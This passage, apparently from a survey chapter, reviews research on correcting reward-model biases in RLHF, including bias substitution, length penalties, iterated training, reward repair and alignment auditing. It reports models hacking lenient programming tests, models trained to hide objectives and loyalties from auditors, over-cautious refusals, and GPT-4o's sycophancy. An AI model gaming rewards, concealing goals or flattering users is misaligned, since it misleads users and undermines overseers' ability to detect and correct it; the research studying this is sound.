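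Liu and Shukla's *Compression at a Cost* (ICML 2026) examined what such a bottleneck removes by training sparse autoencoders on the representations just before and just after it in reward models for safety. The spurious features disappeared entirely, but the safety features also became weaker. Standard reward models also had a higher average score on RewardBench than the best bottleneck setting.

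Both sets of results can be right. Liu and Shukla measured how accurately reward models rank a fixed set of responses, while Miao and colleagues also trained policies. A reward model that ranks less accurately may still be harder for a policy to exploit. The 100% figure is also limited because some information about a feature may remain even when an autoencoder no longer finds it. A probe on the compressed representation would test for that information more directly.

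For missing distinctions, the main problem with a bottleneck is that it keeps what predicts people's choices, which may differ from what they care about. If annotators favour long answers, length predicts their choices, so the bottleneck tends to keep it. Li, Cheng and colleagues make a similar objection to InfoRM, arguing that general compression cannot guarantee that a bias is removed unless it is specified in the training objective.

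If annotators cannot check proofs, however, validity doesn't predict their choices, and training the bottleneck favors discarding it. Compression can then remove a distinction that the representation had encoded but the reward model hadn't used. The outlier test would not help, because a valid and a fabricated proof with the same $z$ are equally far from the reference policy's responses. A developer who uses a bottleneck should therefore also keep the uncompressed embedding, so that they can still probe it for distinctions the annotators missed.

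## What an audit can and cannot certify

Suppose a matched-pair test shows that a reward model gives proofs extra credit for being long. The developer subtracts points for length, repeats the test and finds that length no longer affects the score on the test pairs. A policy trained on the corrected reward may still write worse proofs than before.

The test pairs belong to an audit distribution, the prompts and responses on which developers test a reward model. The policy-induced distribution is what the policy writes after training on the reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) studies corrections that look successful on audit data but fail once a policy trains on the corrected reward. In reward bias substitution, a correction removes the incentive to exploit one feature, and the policy exploits a correlated feature instead. The correction itself causes this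 problem, whereas overoptimisation can happen with a reward that never changes.

### Possible results of correcting one bias

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing the best policy under the original reward with the best policy under the corrected one. They ask whether the average true reward changed, and whether any spurious feature other than the target changed. A spurious feature adds no information about the true reward once you know the other features. How confident an answer sounds might be an example.

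| True reward | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

After a correction for length, the policy might make a harmful substitution by writing shorter proofs that state doubtful steps with great certainty, or overcorrect by leaving out steps the reader needs.

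The definition of substitution counts a change in the other feature in either direction. If the correction made proofs shorter and less overconfident and left the true reward the same, the table would still list this as neutral substitution, although most developers would be pleased with the result. It is therefore worth checking which way the other feature moved before treating substitution as a fault.

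### Why audit data cannot separate the results

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from audit data can always distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. The proof keeps the audit data, the true reward and both versions of the learned reward fixed and varies only the reference policy.

Each response is described by its length $y_1$, confidence $y_2$ and accuracy $y_3$, measured relative to typical values. The true reward is accuracy alone, $y_3$. The learned reward is $y_1 + y_2 + y_3$, and the correction removes length, leaving $y_2 + y_3$. In the audit data, the three features are independent and normally distributed.

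The reference policy's responses are also normally distributed, with a variance of 1 for each feature. Their length has correlation $\rho_c$ with confidence and $\rho_a$ with accuracy, while confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated. Training under a KL penalty then moves the average of each feature by its covariance with the reward, divided by $\beta$. For accuracy, this gives

$$\frac{1+\rho_a}{\beta} \;\text{ before the correction}, \qquad \frac{1}{\beta} \;\text{ after it},$$

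so the correction changes the true reward by $-\rho_a/\beta$. By the same calculation it changes confidence by $-\rho_c/\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, four reference policies give four different results:

| $\rho_c$ | $\rho_a$ | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Harmful substitution |
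| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

(The published proof uses a positive $\rho_c$, so confidence falls instead of rising, but the argument is the same.)

The correction helps if the reference policy's long answers tend to be less accurate than its short ones, because rewarding length was then reducing accuracy, and it hurts if they tend to be more accurate. The audit data are identical in all four cases, so any score computed from them is identical too. Adding more test categories or the true reward of every audit response would not help, because the audit data would still contain no information about which reference policy the developer will train.

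The result also applies to distinctions missing from the reward model. If the learned reward did not depend on accuracy, the correction would still change accuracy by $-\rho_a/\beta$. Fixing a known bias can therefore raise or lower a quality that the reward model does not measure.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem shows that audit scores can fail to settle the question, but they could still be useful most of the time. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment by another team that trained ten reward models on labels with varying amounts of noise, then optimised a policy against each. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation with policy performance of 0.75 under best-of-n selection and 0.61 under PPO. Accuracy would help a developer choose between reward models, but models with similar accuracy still produced substantially different policies.

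The proof also needs the audit data to come from somewhere other than the reference policy. If a developer audits the reference policy's own responses and knows $\beta$, they can estimate the average of any quality $g$ under the optimal policy by reweighting. For responses $y_1, \dots, y_n$ to one prompt, the estimate is

$$\frac{\sum_i g(y_i)\,e^{r(y_i)/\beta}}{\sum_i e^{r(y_i)/\beta}}.$$

Doing this with both the original and the corrected reward estimates every quantity in the classification without any training. The estimates are poor when the optimal policy often produces responses that the reference policy rarely produces. If the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, then $n$ samples give estimates about as precise as $n\,e^{-(s/\beta)^2}$ independent samples from the optimal policy would. That is 37% of $n$ when $s = \beta$, but only about 12 out of 100,000 when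 $s = 3\beta$.

Accuracy benchmarks also miss changes in the scale of a reward model's scores, because they depend only on how the model ranks responses. The optimal policy depends on scale as well. Subtracting a feature from a reward usually changes the spread of the scores, so a correction can alter the policy partly by making the KL penalty stronger or weaker relative to the reward. Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the standard deviation of the scores before and after a correction, which takes almost no extra work.

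The choice of audit data can even reverse the direction of a correction. In one simulation, the learned reward depends on both length and its square. When the audit responses have the same average length as the reference policy's responses, the estimated effect of length is 1, and subtracting it lowers the true reward by 0.10. When the audit responses are shorter on average by 1.5 standard deviations, the estimate is about −1.4. Subtracting this estimate rewards length, and the true reward rises by 0.14 because longer responses are better in this simulation. Each correction eliminates the measured effect of length on its own audit data.

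### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues tested for substitution by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward came from Skywork-V2-8B, the reward model in which Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy had found a preference for invented details. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens in a response, and trained four policies at each setting with different random seeds.

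They then measured accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and on TriviaQA, where the model must write its own answer. On TriviaQA the model also stated how likely its answer was to be right. The AUC is the chance that a correct answer came with higher stated confidence than an incorrect one.

| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
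| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Training without a penalty left accuracy and confidence nearly unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the correction had worked.

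Lamparth and colleagues classify the 8-point result as harmful substitution. Their explanation is that a length penalty discourages hedging, and other research has found that reward models tend to favour confident answers. They did not test whether this reward model favoured confidence in the trained policies' responses, or whether the policies refused more often.

Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 percentage points without a penalty and by 43 with the 8-point penalty. Of the extra 19 points, 15 come from lower accuracy and four from higher confidence. The size of the drop in accuracy is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy from 29% to 52%.

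The 8-point penalty was also stronger than needed to correct the bias. Training without a penalty had lengthened responses by 12 tokens, and the 4-point penalty brought them slightly below their original length. At that setting, the changes in confidence and accuracy were small and inconclusive, which Lamparth and colleagues attributed to having only four seeds. The clear harm appeared when the penalty made responses 22 tokens shorter than before training. The experiment is good evidence that a length penalty can do harm that response length and MMLU scores don't reveal, but weaker evidence that removing only the original bias would have caused such harm.

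Earlier work with the same kind of penalty had somewhat similar results in three other language models. GPT-4's preference for the penalised policy still declined late in training, and the remaining reward hacking took the form of over-cautious refusals. That evidence is qualitative, and nobody compared the refusals with those of an unpenalised policy.

A length penalty might also encourage sycophancy, if sycophantic responses tend to be shorter. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. In the GRPO experiment, however, the penalty had no statistically significant effect on how often the model abandoned its answers when challenged.

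### Corrections that pass their own audit

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published corrections for length. They generated 64 responses to each prompt and selected the one that each of five reward models scored highest, with and without the correction.

One of the methods fits a curve of score against length across a whole dataset and subtracts it from the scores. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, this cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n selection only compares responses to the same prompt, and within prompts the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. For one reward model it went from 0.065 to −0.138, so a mild preference for long responses became a stronger preference for short ones.

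The pooled correlation is misleading because some prompts get both longer responses and higher scores than others. These differences between prompts contribute to the correlation across the dataset but don't affect which response to a given prompt wins.

Correcting the reward models had small and mixed effects on quality. The corrected models' choices beat the uncorrected models' choices between 48.2% and 51.2% of the time. The win rate was significantly below half for two of the five reward models, significantly above half for two others, and about half for the fifth. The largest loss was on school maths problems, where one reward model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

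The other method, from Fein and colleagues, removes a length direction from the embedding. It improved the win rate for four of the five reward models and lowered it to 46.2% for the fifth. Several members of their team also worked on the new paper, so an independent comparison would be welcome.

### What thirty published corrections reported

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 works on reducing biases in preference learning. None reported enough to certify a success:

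- Five showed the true reward falling in at least one setting. For two of these, the evidence comes from the re-tests above and not from the original papers.
- Twelve showed an improvement in the policy but did not report what happened to a stated set of other spurious features.
- Thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on the quality of a policy's responses.

No work measured the trained policy's confidence, although a length penalty could easily affect it.

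Most of these corrections may well have worked, since a lack of certification is not evidence of failure. Lamparth and colleagues also came up with the standard themselves, after nearly all of the works had appeared. For many developers, evidence that a policy improved overall would be enough. But a contaminated success can leave a new bias that gets worse in the next round of training, and measuring overall quality would not reveal it.

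### What certification would take

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a developer who knows the average true reward and the average of every spurious feature under both policies can always classify the correction. The proof is short because the categories are defined by exactly those averages, but the averages are difficult to measure in practice.

To check a correction, the developer has to train one policy against the original reward and another against the corrected reward, then measure the quality of both with a judge that does not share the reward's faults. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the comparison with reference policies from two model families. With four random seeds per condition, each correction would take 16 training runs to check.

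Best-of-n selection takes less compute than training a policy against each reward model, because every reward model can choose from the same pool of responses. Sampling 64 responses to each of 512 prompts gives a pool of 32,768. But choosing the best of 64 moves the policy by a KL divergence of at most about 3.2, so it would not reveal a fault that appears only after longer training.

No measured change is exactly zero, so the developer also needs a tolerance. Lamparth and colleagues suggest a default that is about twice the standard error at the usual 5% level. A smaller and noisier experiment therefore has a wider tolerance and is more likely to count a feature as unchanged. A fixed margin and an equivalence test, like the one for matched pairs, would avoid this problem.

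If the true reward falls, the developer can try subtracting only part of the estimated bias. If a partial correction raises the true reward, the full correction was too strong. If every strength lowers it, the feature probably contained useful information. In the example with normal distributions, a correction of strength $c$ changes the true reward by $-c\rho_a/\beta$, so no partial correction helps when long answers tend to be more accurate.

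### Features that nobody lists

Tracking several features can show only that none of those features changed, so Lamparth and colleagues say that a developer should claim only "no substitution within the measured panel".

If the policy starts to exploit an unlisted feature and its answers get worse, the measured true reward should still fall. The developer would wrongly classify the result as overcorrection, but would at least know that something had gone wrong.

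This safeguard depends entirely on how the developer measures the true reward. If the team in the length-penalty experiment had measured it with MMLU and tracked only sycophancy, they would have found nothing wrong with the 8-point penalty. They detected the problem because they used TriviaQA, which happened to be sensitive to it.

Distinctions that the evaluators cannot detect are a worse problem. Suppose a correction for length leads a policy to fabricate proofs more often, and the judge measuring the true reward cannot check proofs. The judge may prefer the new proofs because they are concise. If confidence and sycophancy stay the same, the correction counts as a success by every measurement the developer has. Automated searches for biases can suggest more features to track, but the developer then has to measure them in the trained policy's responses.

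### Auditing the trained policy directly

An auditor can also search a trained policy for any behaviour its developers did not intend, without working from a list of features. Researchers test auditing methods by planting a fault in a model and seeing whether auditors can find it.

*Diff Mining* (2026) describes a 2025 auditing game in which researchers tried to discover a language model's hidden objectives. The organisers had given the model 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, such as that they score recipes higher for containing chocolate, and had then trained it to hide these beliefs.

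*Diff Mining* applies a newer method to the same model. The method compares the scores that two versions of a model give to possible next tokens to find out what fine-tuning changed. The tokens that stood out included "chocolate" and the name of a programming language that featured in another of the beliefs. "AI" also ranked highly, which pointed to the common theme. Nobody had to suggest chocolate in advance, though an auditor would still have to work out what each token meant.

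Comparing two versions of a model works well for finding what training added or eroded. It works less well for a distinction that training did not change. For example, if both versions fabricate proofs equally often, the comparison would show no difference, even if they do so most of the time.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) makes such tests more systematic. It contains 56 models, covering 14 hidden behaviours, two ways of instilling each and two levels of training to conceal it. The behaviours include sycophantic deference, opposition to AI regulation and hidden loyalties, and the models do not disclose them when asked. An AI agent investigates each model over several turns and then predicts its hidden behaviour. The agent did best with tools that generate and manage conversations with the model and have no access to its internal workings.

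Internal access can still provide useful leads. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes an agent that used interpretability tools to hypothesize that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the model. The agent also found the hidden goal in a challenge that its developers had previously given to teams of human researchers. The developers report using this agent and two others to help audit models such as Claude 4.

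These results show that auditors can find some faults without being told what they are. But in a test with a planted fault, the auditor knows there is something to find, and the organisers know the right answer. When an audit of a real model finds nothing, the model may have no fault, or the auditor may have missed one. A missing distinction may also be harder to notice than a striking habit like recommending bottled water, because fabricated proofs can look normal.

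An audit's result also depends on which prompts it uses. Lamparth and colleagues cite a case in which safety training appeared to succeed on prompts like those used in training, but the model remained misaligned on agentic tasks.

### Forecasting hacking from what the policy knows

A policy may recognise a gap in its reward before it starts to exploit it. Researchers studied this by training models on programming tasks whose automatic tests could pass incorrect programs. During training, they used each model's written reasoning, direct probes and internal activations to measure whether the model could tell that a program was wrong, predict that the tests would accept it anyway, and reason about the difference.

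These abilities developed in stages before sustained hacking began. A model's current score on the direct probes predicted when hacking would start and how severe it would become, even while visible hacking was rare. Suppressing the associated activation directions reduced hacking, which suggests that the model was using this knowledge to hack.

When the researchers changed the evaluator, the models shifted to exploiting whichever gap still earned a reward. Rewarding actual correctness suppressed the hacking, but the knowledge behind it persisted. A low rate of hacking is therefore poor evidence that a policy has not learned where its reward can be exploited.

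A developer could test for missing distinctions without a list of features by asking a policy which of its responses are good and which ones the reward model would score highly, then reading the cases where the two answers differ. Some of those cases may involve distinctions the developer had never considered. Programming suits this method because researchers can check the policy's judgement by running more thorough tests. The method finds only gaps that the policy can detect. A policy that cannot tell valid proofs from fabricated ones would give matching answers to both questions, and could go on writing fabricated proofs.

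## Repairing the reward after the policy has been trained

Developers often discover only after training a policy that its reward ignores or misjudges something. They can repair the reward with new comparisons, a correction term or a retrained reward model, but the policy still reflects the old reward. They then have to either train again from the original model or continue training the current policy.

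Continuing to train the existing policy with the repaired reward takes less work than restarting training, and in theory it can lead to exactly the same policy. In practice it can fail, because training acts only on responses that the policy still produces.

### When continuing is as good as restarting

A developer who continues training after repairing the reward must choose which model's parameters to start from and which model to use as the anchor, the model that the KL penalty keeps the policy close to. Of these two choices, only the anchor affects the ideal optimum.

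Suppose the first round of training reached that optimum. The first policy is then the reference policy reweighted by the old reward $r_1$, the formula behind the result about equal odds:

$$\pi_1(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_1(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The developer works out a correction $c(x,y)$, the amount to add to each old score, and trains on the correction alone with $\pi_1$ as the anchor. The same formula applies, with $\pi_1$ in place of the reference policy:

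$$\pi_2(y \mid x) \propto \pi_1(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{c(x,y)}{\beta}\right) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_1(x,y)+c(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Training the original model on the repaired reward $r_1 + c$ would give the same policy, provided the penalty strength $\beta$ stays the same. If the developer halves $\beta$ for the second round, the correction has twice the weight.

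Training on a complete new reward $r_2$ while keeping $\pi_1$ as the anchor is an easy mistake. The resulting policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp((r_1+r_2)/\beta)$, so the old reward still has full weight, including its errors.

Suppose the original model is equally likely to write a valid proof or a fabricated one, and $\beta = 0.5$. The old reward scores fabricated proofs one point higher than valid ones, and the repaired reward scores them one point lower, so the correction raises the score of valid proofs by two points relative to fabricated ones.

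| Training | Reward | Anchor | Odds of valid to fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1 : 1 |
| First round | Old | Original model | 1 : 7.4 |
| Restart | Repaired | Original model | 7.4 : 1 |
| Continue | Correction only | First policy | 7.4 : 1 |
| Continue | Repaired, in full | First policy | 1 : 1 |
| Continue | Repaired, in full | Original model | 7.4 : 1 |

Training on the full repaired reward, with the first policy as the anchor, leaves the policy equally likely to produce valid and fabricated proofs, even though the new reward scores them correctly. Another round on the same reward, anchored to the latest policy, would raise the odds in favor of valid proofs to 7.4 to 1. But each such round adds another copy of the new reward, which has the same effect as weakening the penalty and also amplifies any errors in the new reward.

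A missing distinction is easier to repair late than one that was given the wrong weight, at least at the ideal optimum. If the old reward gave valid and fabricated proofs equal scores, the first policy keeps the original odds between them, so there is no old error to undo for that pair. Every way of continuing training listed in the table then gives odds of 7.4 to 1.

The old reward may still have done indirect damage by favouring something else. In the earlier example of a reward for warmth, training left a policy that was warm 88% of the time and accurate only 45%. Adding one point of reward for accuracy raises accuracy to 86%, whether the developer restarts or continues training. If the developer instead trains on the full new reward, warmth plus accuracy, and keeps the first policy as the anchor, warmth counts twice, and the final policy is warm 97% of the time and accurate 84%.

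### Responses too rare to sample

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference policy gives every response a nonzero probability, the optimal policy under a KL penalty does too. Some of those probabilities can still be far too small for training to use, although the paper presents the result as a guarantee against collapse onto a few responses.

Suppose the original model was equally likely to write a valid or a fabricated proof, and the old reward scored valid proofs lower by $10\beta$. With $\beta = 0.5$, this is a deficit of five points. The odds of a valid proof fall to $e^{-10}$, or about 0.000045. The chance that 1,000 samples contain at least one valid proof is then

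$$1 - (1 - 0.000045)^{1000} \approx 4.4\%.$$

It would take about 15,000 samples to have an even chance of seeing a valid proof. An algorithm that draws a group of 16 responses to each prompt would find one in about 1 of every 1,400 groups.

The repaired reward could score a valid proof correctly, but the policy almost never gives it one to score. The effect on training is easiest to see in a simplified policy where each response has its own adjustable parameter $\theta_y$ and $\pi(y) \propto e^{\theta_y}$. Leaving out the KL penalty, the average reward changes with $\theta_y$ at the rate

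$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]\big).$$

If the repaired reward scores valid proofs higher by $\Delta$, this rate is $\Delta/4$ for a policy that produces valid proofs half the time. For the policy trained on the old reward, it is about $0.000045\,\Delta$, roughly 5,500 times smaller. That figure is an average over possible batches. About 96% of this policy's batches of 1,000 responses contain no valid proof, so training on them does not directly reinforce valid proofs. A real network might still make some progress by learning from partly valid proofs, because it shares parameters across responses.

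A policy's coverage is how often it produces good responses. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) studies algorithms that interact with a pretrained model by sampling from it, and proves that the model's coverage sets a minimum running time for any such algorithm. Poor coverage does not necessarily increase how much data a learner needs, so the obstacle is the search for good responses.

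*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) points out that best-of-n selection always samples from the original model, whereas reinforcement learning samples from a policy that keeps changing. The progress of reinforcement learning therefore depends on the current policy's coverage, which may be much worse than the original model's. This is a strong reason to restart from the original model, which in the proof example writes a valid proof half the time.

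*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tested the extreme case by rewarding models only for producing a particular quotation. Some of the models had first been fine-tuned to make the quotation more or less likely. The quotation's starting probability strongly affected whether reinforcement learning succeeded. An unmodified 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a version fine-tuned away from the quotation never produced it during training, so they received no reward and learned nothing.

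An exact quotation is an unusually hard target because a near miss gets no reward. A reward model that gives partial credit would provide more guidance. The experiment also suggests that a developer could continue training without restarting by showing the policy examples of the missing responses before training it on the repaired reward. The developer would then need a source of good examples as well as a good reward.

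### How much variety comes back

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much variety a family of models loses in training. They used the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, whose developers released the model from every stage of training. For each prompt, they generated 16 answers and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The figures below are averages over 15 tasks, as percentages of the base model's variety:

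| Models | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think models learned from the written reasoning of two other models, while the Instruct models learned from a broader set of sources. The RL-Zero models skipped fine-tuning and DPO.

The Instruct line provides a test of recovery because it started from the Think model after fine-tuning, when most of the variety was already gone. Training on about 2.2 million new examples recovered a median of 40% of what the Think model had lost. The reinforcement learning stage of the Think line recovered only about 5%, even though it had no KL penalty to restrain the policy. Turning off the Think models' written reasoning recovered almost none of the variety and lowered accuracy on hard tasks.

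Losing some of the variety was beneficial. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, less than 10% of the decline in variety remained on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, so training there had mainly removed mistakes. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions about format, 83% of the decline remained.

These figures are only suggestive evidence about reward repair. A policy can regain variety without regaining the responses it lost, because the new examples add their own variety. Karouzos and colleagues note that their measures cannot identify which perspectives have disappeared. Sixteen samples are also too few to show whether a missing response has a probability of one in a thousand or one in a million, a difference that matters a great deal to a developer deciding whether to continue.

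Fine-tuning on more samples from the target population seems to help. In every experiment in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026), more of this data moved the variety of the models' outputs towards the target population's, whether the models had started with too little variety or too much.

Changing the prompt can also bring back responses that training has made rare. *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026) gave models 256 attempts at each problem and measured the share they solved at least once. A base model with 1.7 billion parameters solved 51.2%, and one trained version solved 47.5%. With added instructions about how to approach the problems, the same trained version solved 50.8%. It could still find many solutions that it had stopped finding without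 the instructions, which fits the earlier evidence that training often bypasses a behaviour without erasing it.

This did not work for a model with 4 billion parameters. Training had not reduced its coverage, and the instructions lowered the base model's share from 63.3% to 55.8%. Still, a developer could use a prompt to draw out rare responses, score them with the repaired reward, and train the policy to give them without the prompt.

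### Four rounds of iterated RLHF

In iterated RLHF, developers repeatedly collect comparisons on the latest policy's responses, retrain the reward model and train the policy again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared several ways of doing this on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human feedback. Each round had four steps:

1. The current policy, with 410 million parameters, wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions.
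2. A "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human annotators and labelled the pairs.
3. A new reward model with 70 million parameters learned from the labels. It started from the same checkpoint every time, with a new final layer.
4. PPO trained a policy on the new reward for 6,000 steps.

They ran four rounds with eight random seeds in nearly every setting. The policy in each round started from one of three places:

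- the original model, which had learned only from example answers
- the policy from the previous round
- an average of the parameters that the previous round had started and finished with.

Restarting the policy from the original model was the most reliable method. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the original model exceeded about 200. By the fourth round, restarted policies kept positive gold scores even at high divergences. The repaired reward models were also closer to the gold model on the responses that policies produced during training.

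Policies that continued from the previous round did much worse. They overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, with average gold scores no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. Policies that restarted improved every time, using the same method of sampling comparisons from all rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy, meaning that the policy's responses had become too predictable for training to find better ones.

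Averaging the parameters steadily improved the mean result, but it did not recover the seeds that had overoptimised most. It worked better with a 160-million-parameter reward model. Wolf and colleagues think it might eventually match or overtake restarting, but they did not run enough rounds to find out.

The old reward's presence in the anchor probably explains little of this. The penalty strength was only 0.0001, so a policy 200 units from its anchor lost just 0.02 points. An ideal optimiser would therefore have largely ignored the anchor and followed the newest reward. The policies did not, which suggests that the sampling problem was the cause.

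A developer who discards the policy and restarts can still keep the comparisons collected from it. The best results came from training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far, rather than on only the newest comparisons or a fixed-size sample of them. Comparisons from a failed policy are especially useful because they cover the responses that the old reward misjudged.

When training restarts, each new policy has to relearn what the previous one did well. Wolf and colleagues say this limits the gains that continued optimisation might bring. In their experiment, restarting took no more computing than continuing, because every policy trained for the same number of steps. Four rounds took about 35 hours on a single graphics processor. Restarting would take far more computing for a company that had trained a much larger model for months. Training reward models on all past comparisons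 also takes more computing with each round.

Even with restarts, the improvement slowed after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. The gold model supplied all the labels in place of human annotators, so the new labels could reveal any fault the gold model could detect. If human annotators cannot check proofs, having them compare more proofs from the latest policy will not repair the reward for proofs.

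### Correcting a reward with comparisons

Instead of learning a whole new reward, developers can keep the old one and learn only what to add to it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, call their version Preference-Based Reward Repair. It starts from a reward that a person wrote by hand, and after round $t$ the repaired reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$ is

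$$\hat r_{t+1}(s,a,s') = r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g_t(s,a,s'),$$

where $g_t$ is a neural network. Each round compares the behaviour of a policy trained on the current reward with that of a reference policy, then fits the correction to all the comparisons so far.

When people prefer the reference policy's behaviour but the reward ranks it lower, the correction could raise that behaviour's score or lower the score of the behaviour people rejected. The method favours the second option. It also discourages changes where the old reward already matches people's preferences.

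To see why this helps, suppose the old reward gives option A 10 points, option B 6 and option C 8, but C is actually best, followed by B and then A. The policy chooses A, the reference policy chooses B, and people prefer B. If the correction lowers A's score below B's, the policy next chooses C, the best option, after only one comparison. If the correction instead raises B's score above 10, the policy chooses B, as the reference policy does, and never tries C.

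The method can also stop too early. Suppose option D is better still, but the old reward gives it only 3 points. Once the policy has reached C, people and the reward both rank C above B, so there is no mismatch to trigger a search for D.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four simulations with known faults in the reward:

| Task | Fault in the original reward | Comparisons per round |
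|---|---|---|
| Pandemic policy | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | 6,241 |
| Insulin for diabetes | Puts the cost of treatment before the patient's health | 1,521 |
| Motorway traffic | Rewards average speed, so cars block the slip road | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes | Treats every tomato as watered when the agent visits a sprinkler | 361 |

After two rounds, the repaired rewards produced much better policies on three of the tasks than any of the alternatives, which included learning a reward from scratch. On the traffic task, the method only matched the best alternative. The policies eventually did better than the reference policy on all four tasks.

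The comparison counts look large partly because the method compares every sampled run of one policy with every sampled run of the other, so the 6,241 comparisons in a pandemic round involve only 79 runs from each policy. People might be able to provide much of the same information by ranking those 158 runs, though they are long and would be hard to judge. The experiments used simulated judgements based on the true reward because asking human experts would have cost too much.

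The pandemic task is direct evidence against the strong form of the claim, that later training can never restore a distinction the reward has lost. The original reward did not account for political cost. New comparisons supplied the missing information, and fresh policies trained on the repaired reward came close to the best achievable result.

This result is weaker evidence that a badly trained policy can recover, because only the reward carried over from one round to the next. Each round of policy training started again from the reference policy's parameters on the pandemic, insulin and traffic tasks, and from random parameters on the tomato task.

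A rival method also learns a correction, but it compares only runs of its own policy, which can cover too little. On the tomato task, the policy headed for the sprinkler and passed three tomatoes on the way. People preferred the runs that watered more of these tomatoes, so the correction made that part of the map even more attractive. The policy never visited the other tomatoes, so nobody could express a preference about them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that their own method worked about as well with a randomly initialised reference policy as with a sensible one, so the reference policy mainly needs to behave differently from the policy being repaired.

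The method needs a starting reward that is partly right. When the starting reward was a random neural network, the method failed to find a nearly optimal policy on the tomato task. A repaired reward can also fail again under further training. On the insulin task, policies got worse when they trained for much longer than the policies used during the repair, which means the correction had not covered everything a more thoroughly optimised policy would do.

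### Repairs to deployed models

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

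This is a misweighted distinction, because the primary reward still counted against sycophancy. Suppose that reward takes off one point for flattery and the users' ratings add two. If the ratings have a weight of 0.3, flattery costs the model 0.4 points overall. If their weight rises to 0.6, flattery earns 0.2 points, although neither signal has changed. (OpenAI did not publish the actual weights.)

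OpenAI's tests before the launch looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday and by Sunday had seen enough to act. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

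A rollback is the quickest kind of restart because the developer already has a policy that wasn't trained on the faulty reward. But it loses any other improvements from the update and leaves the reward unchanged, so the next model trained on the same signals could develop the same fault. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it would also refine its training techniques and system prompts to steer models away from sycophancy.

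OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors from GPT-5.1 onwards. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces this to a reward for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of those that mentioned goblins.

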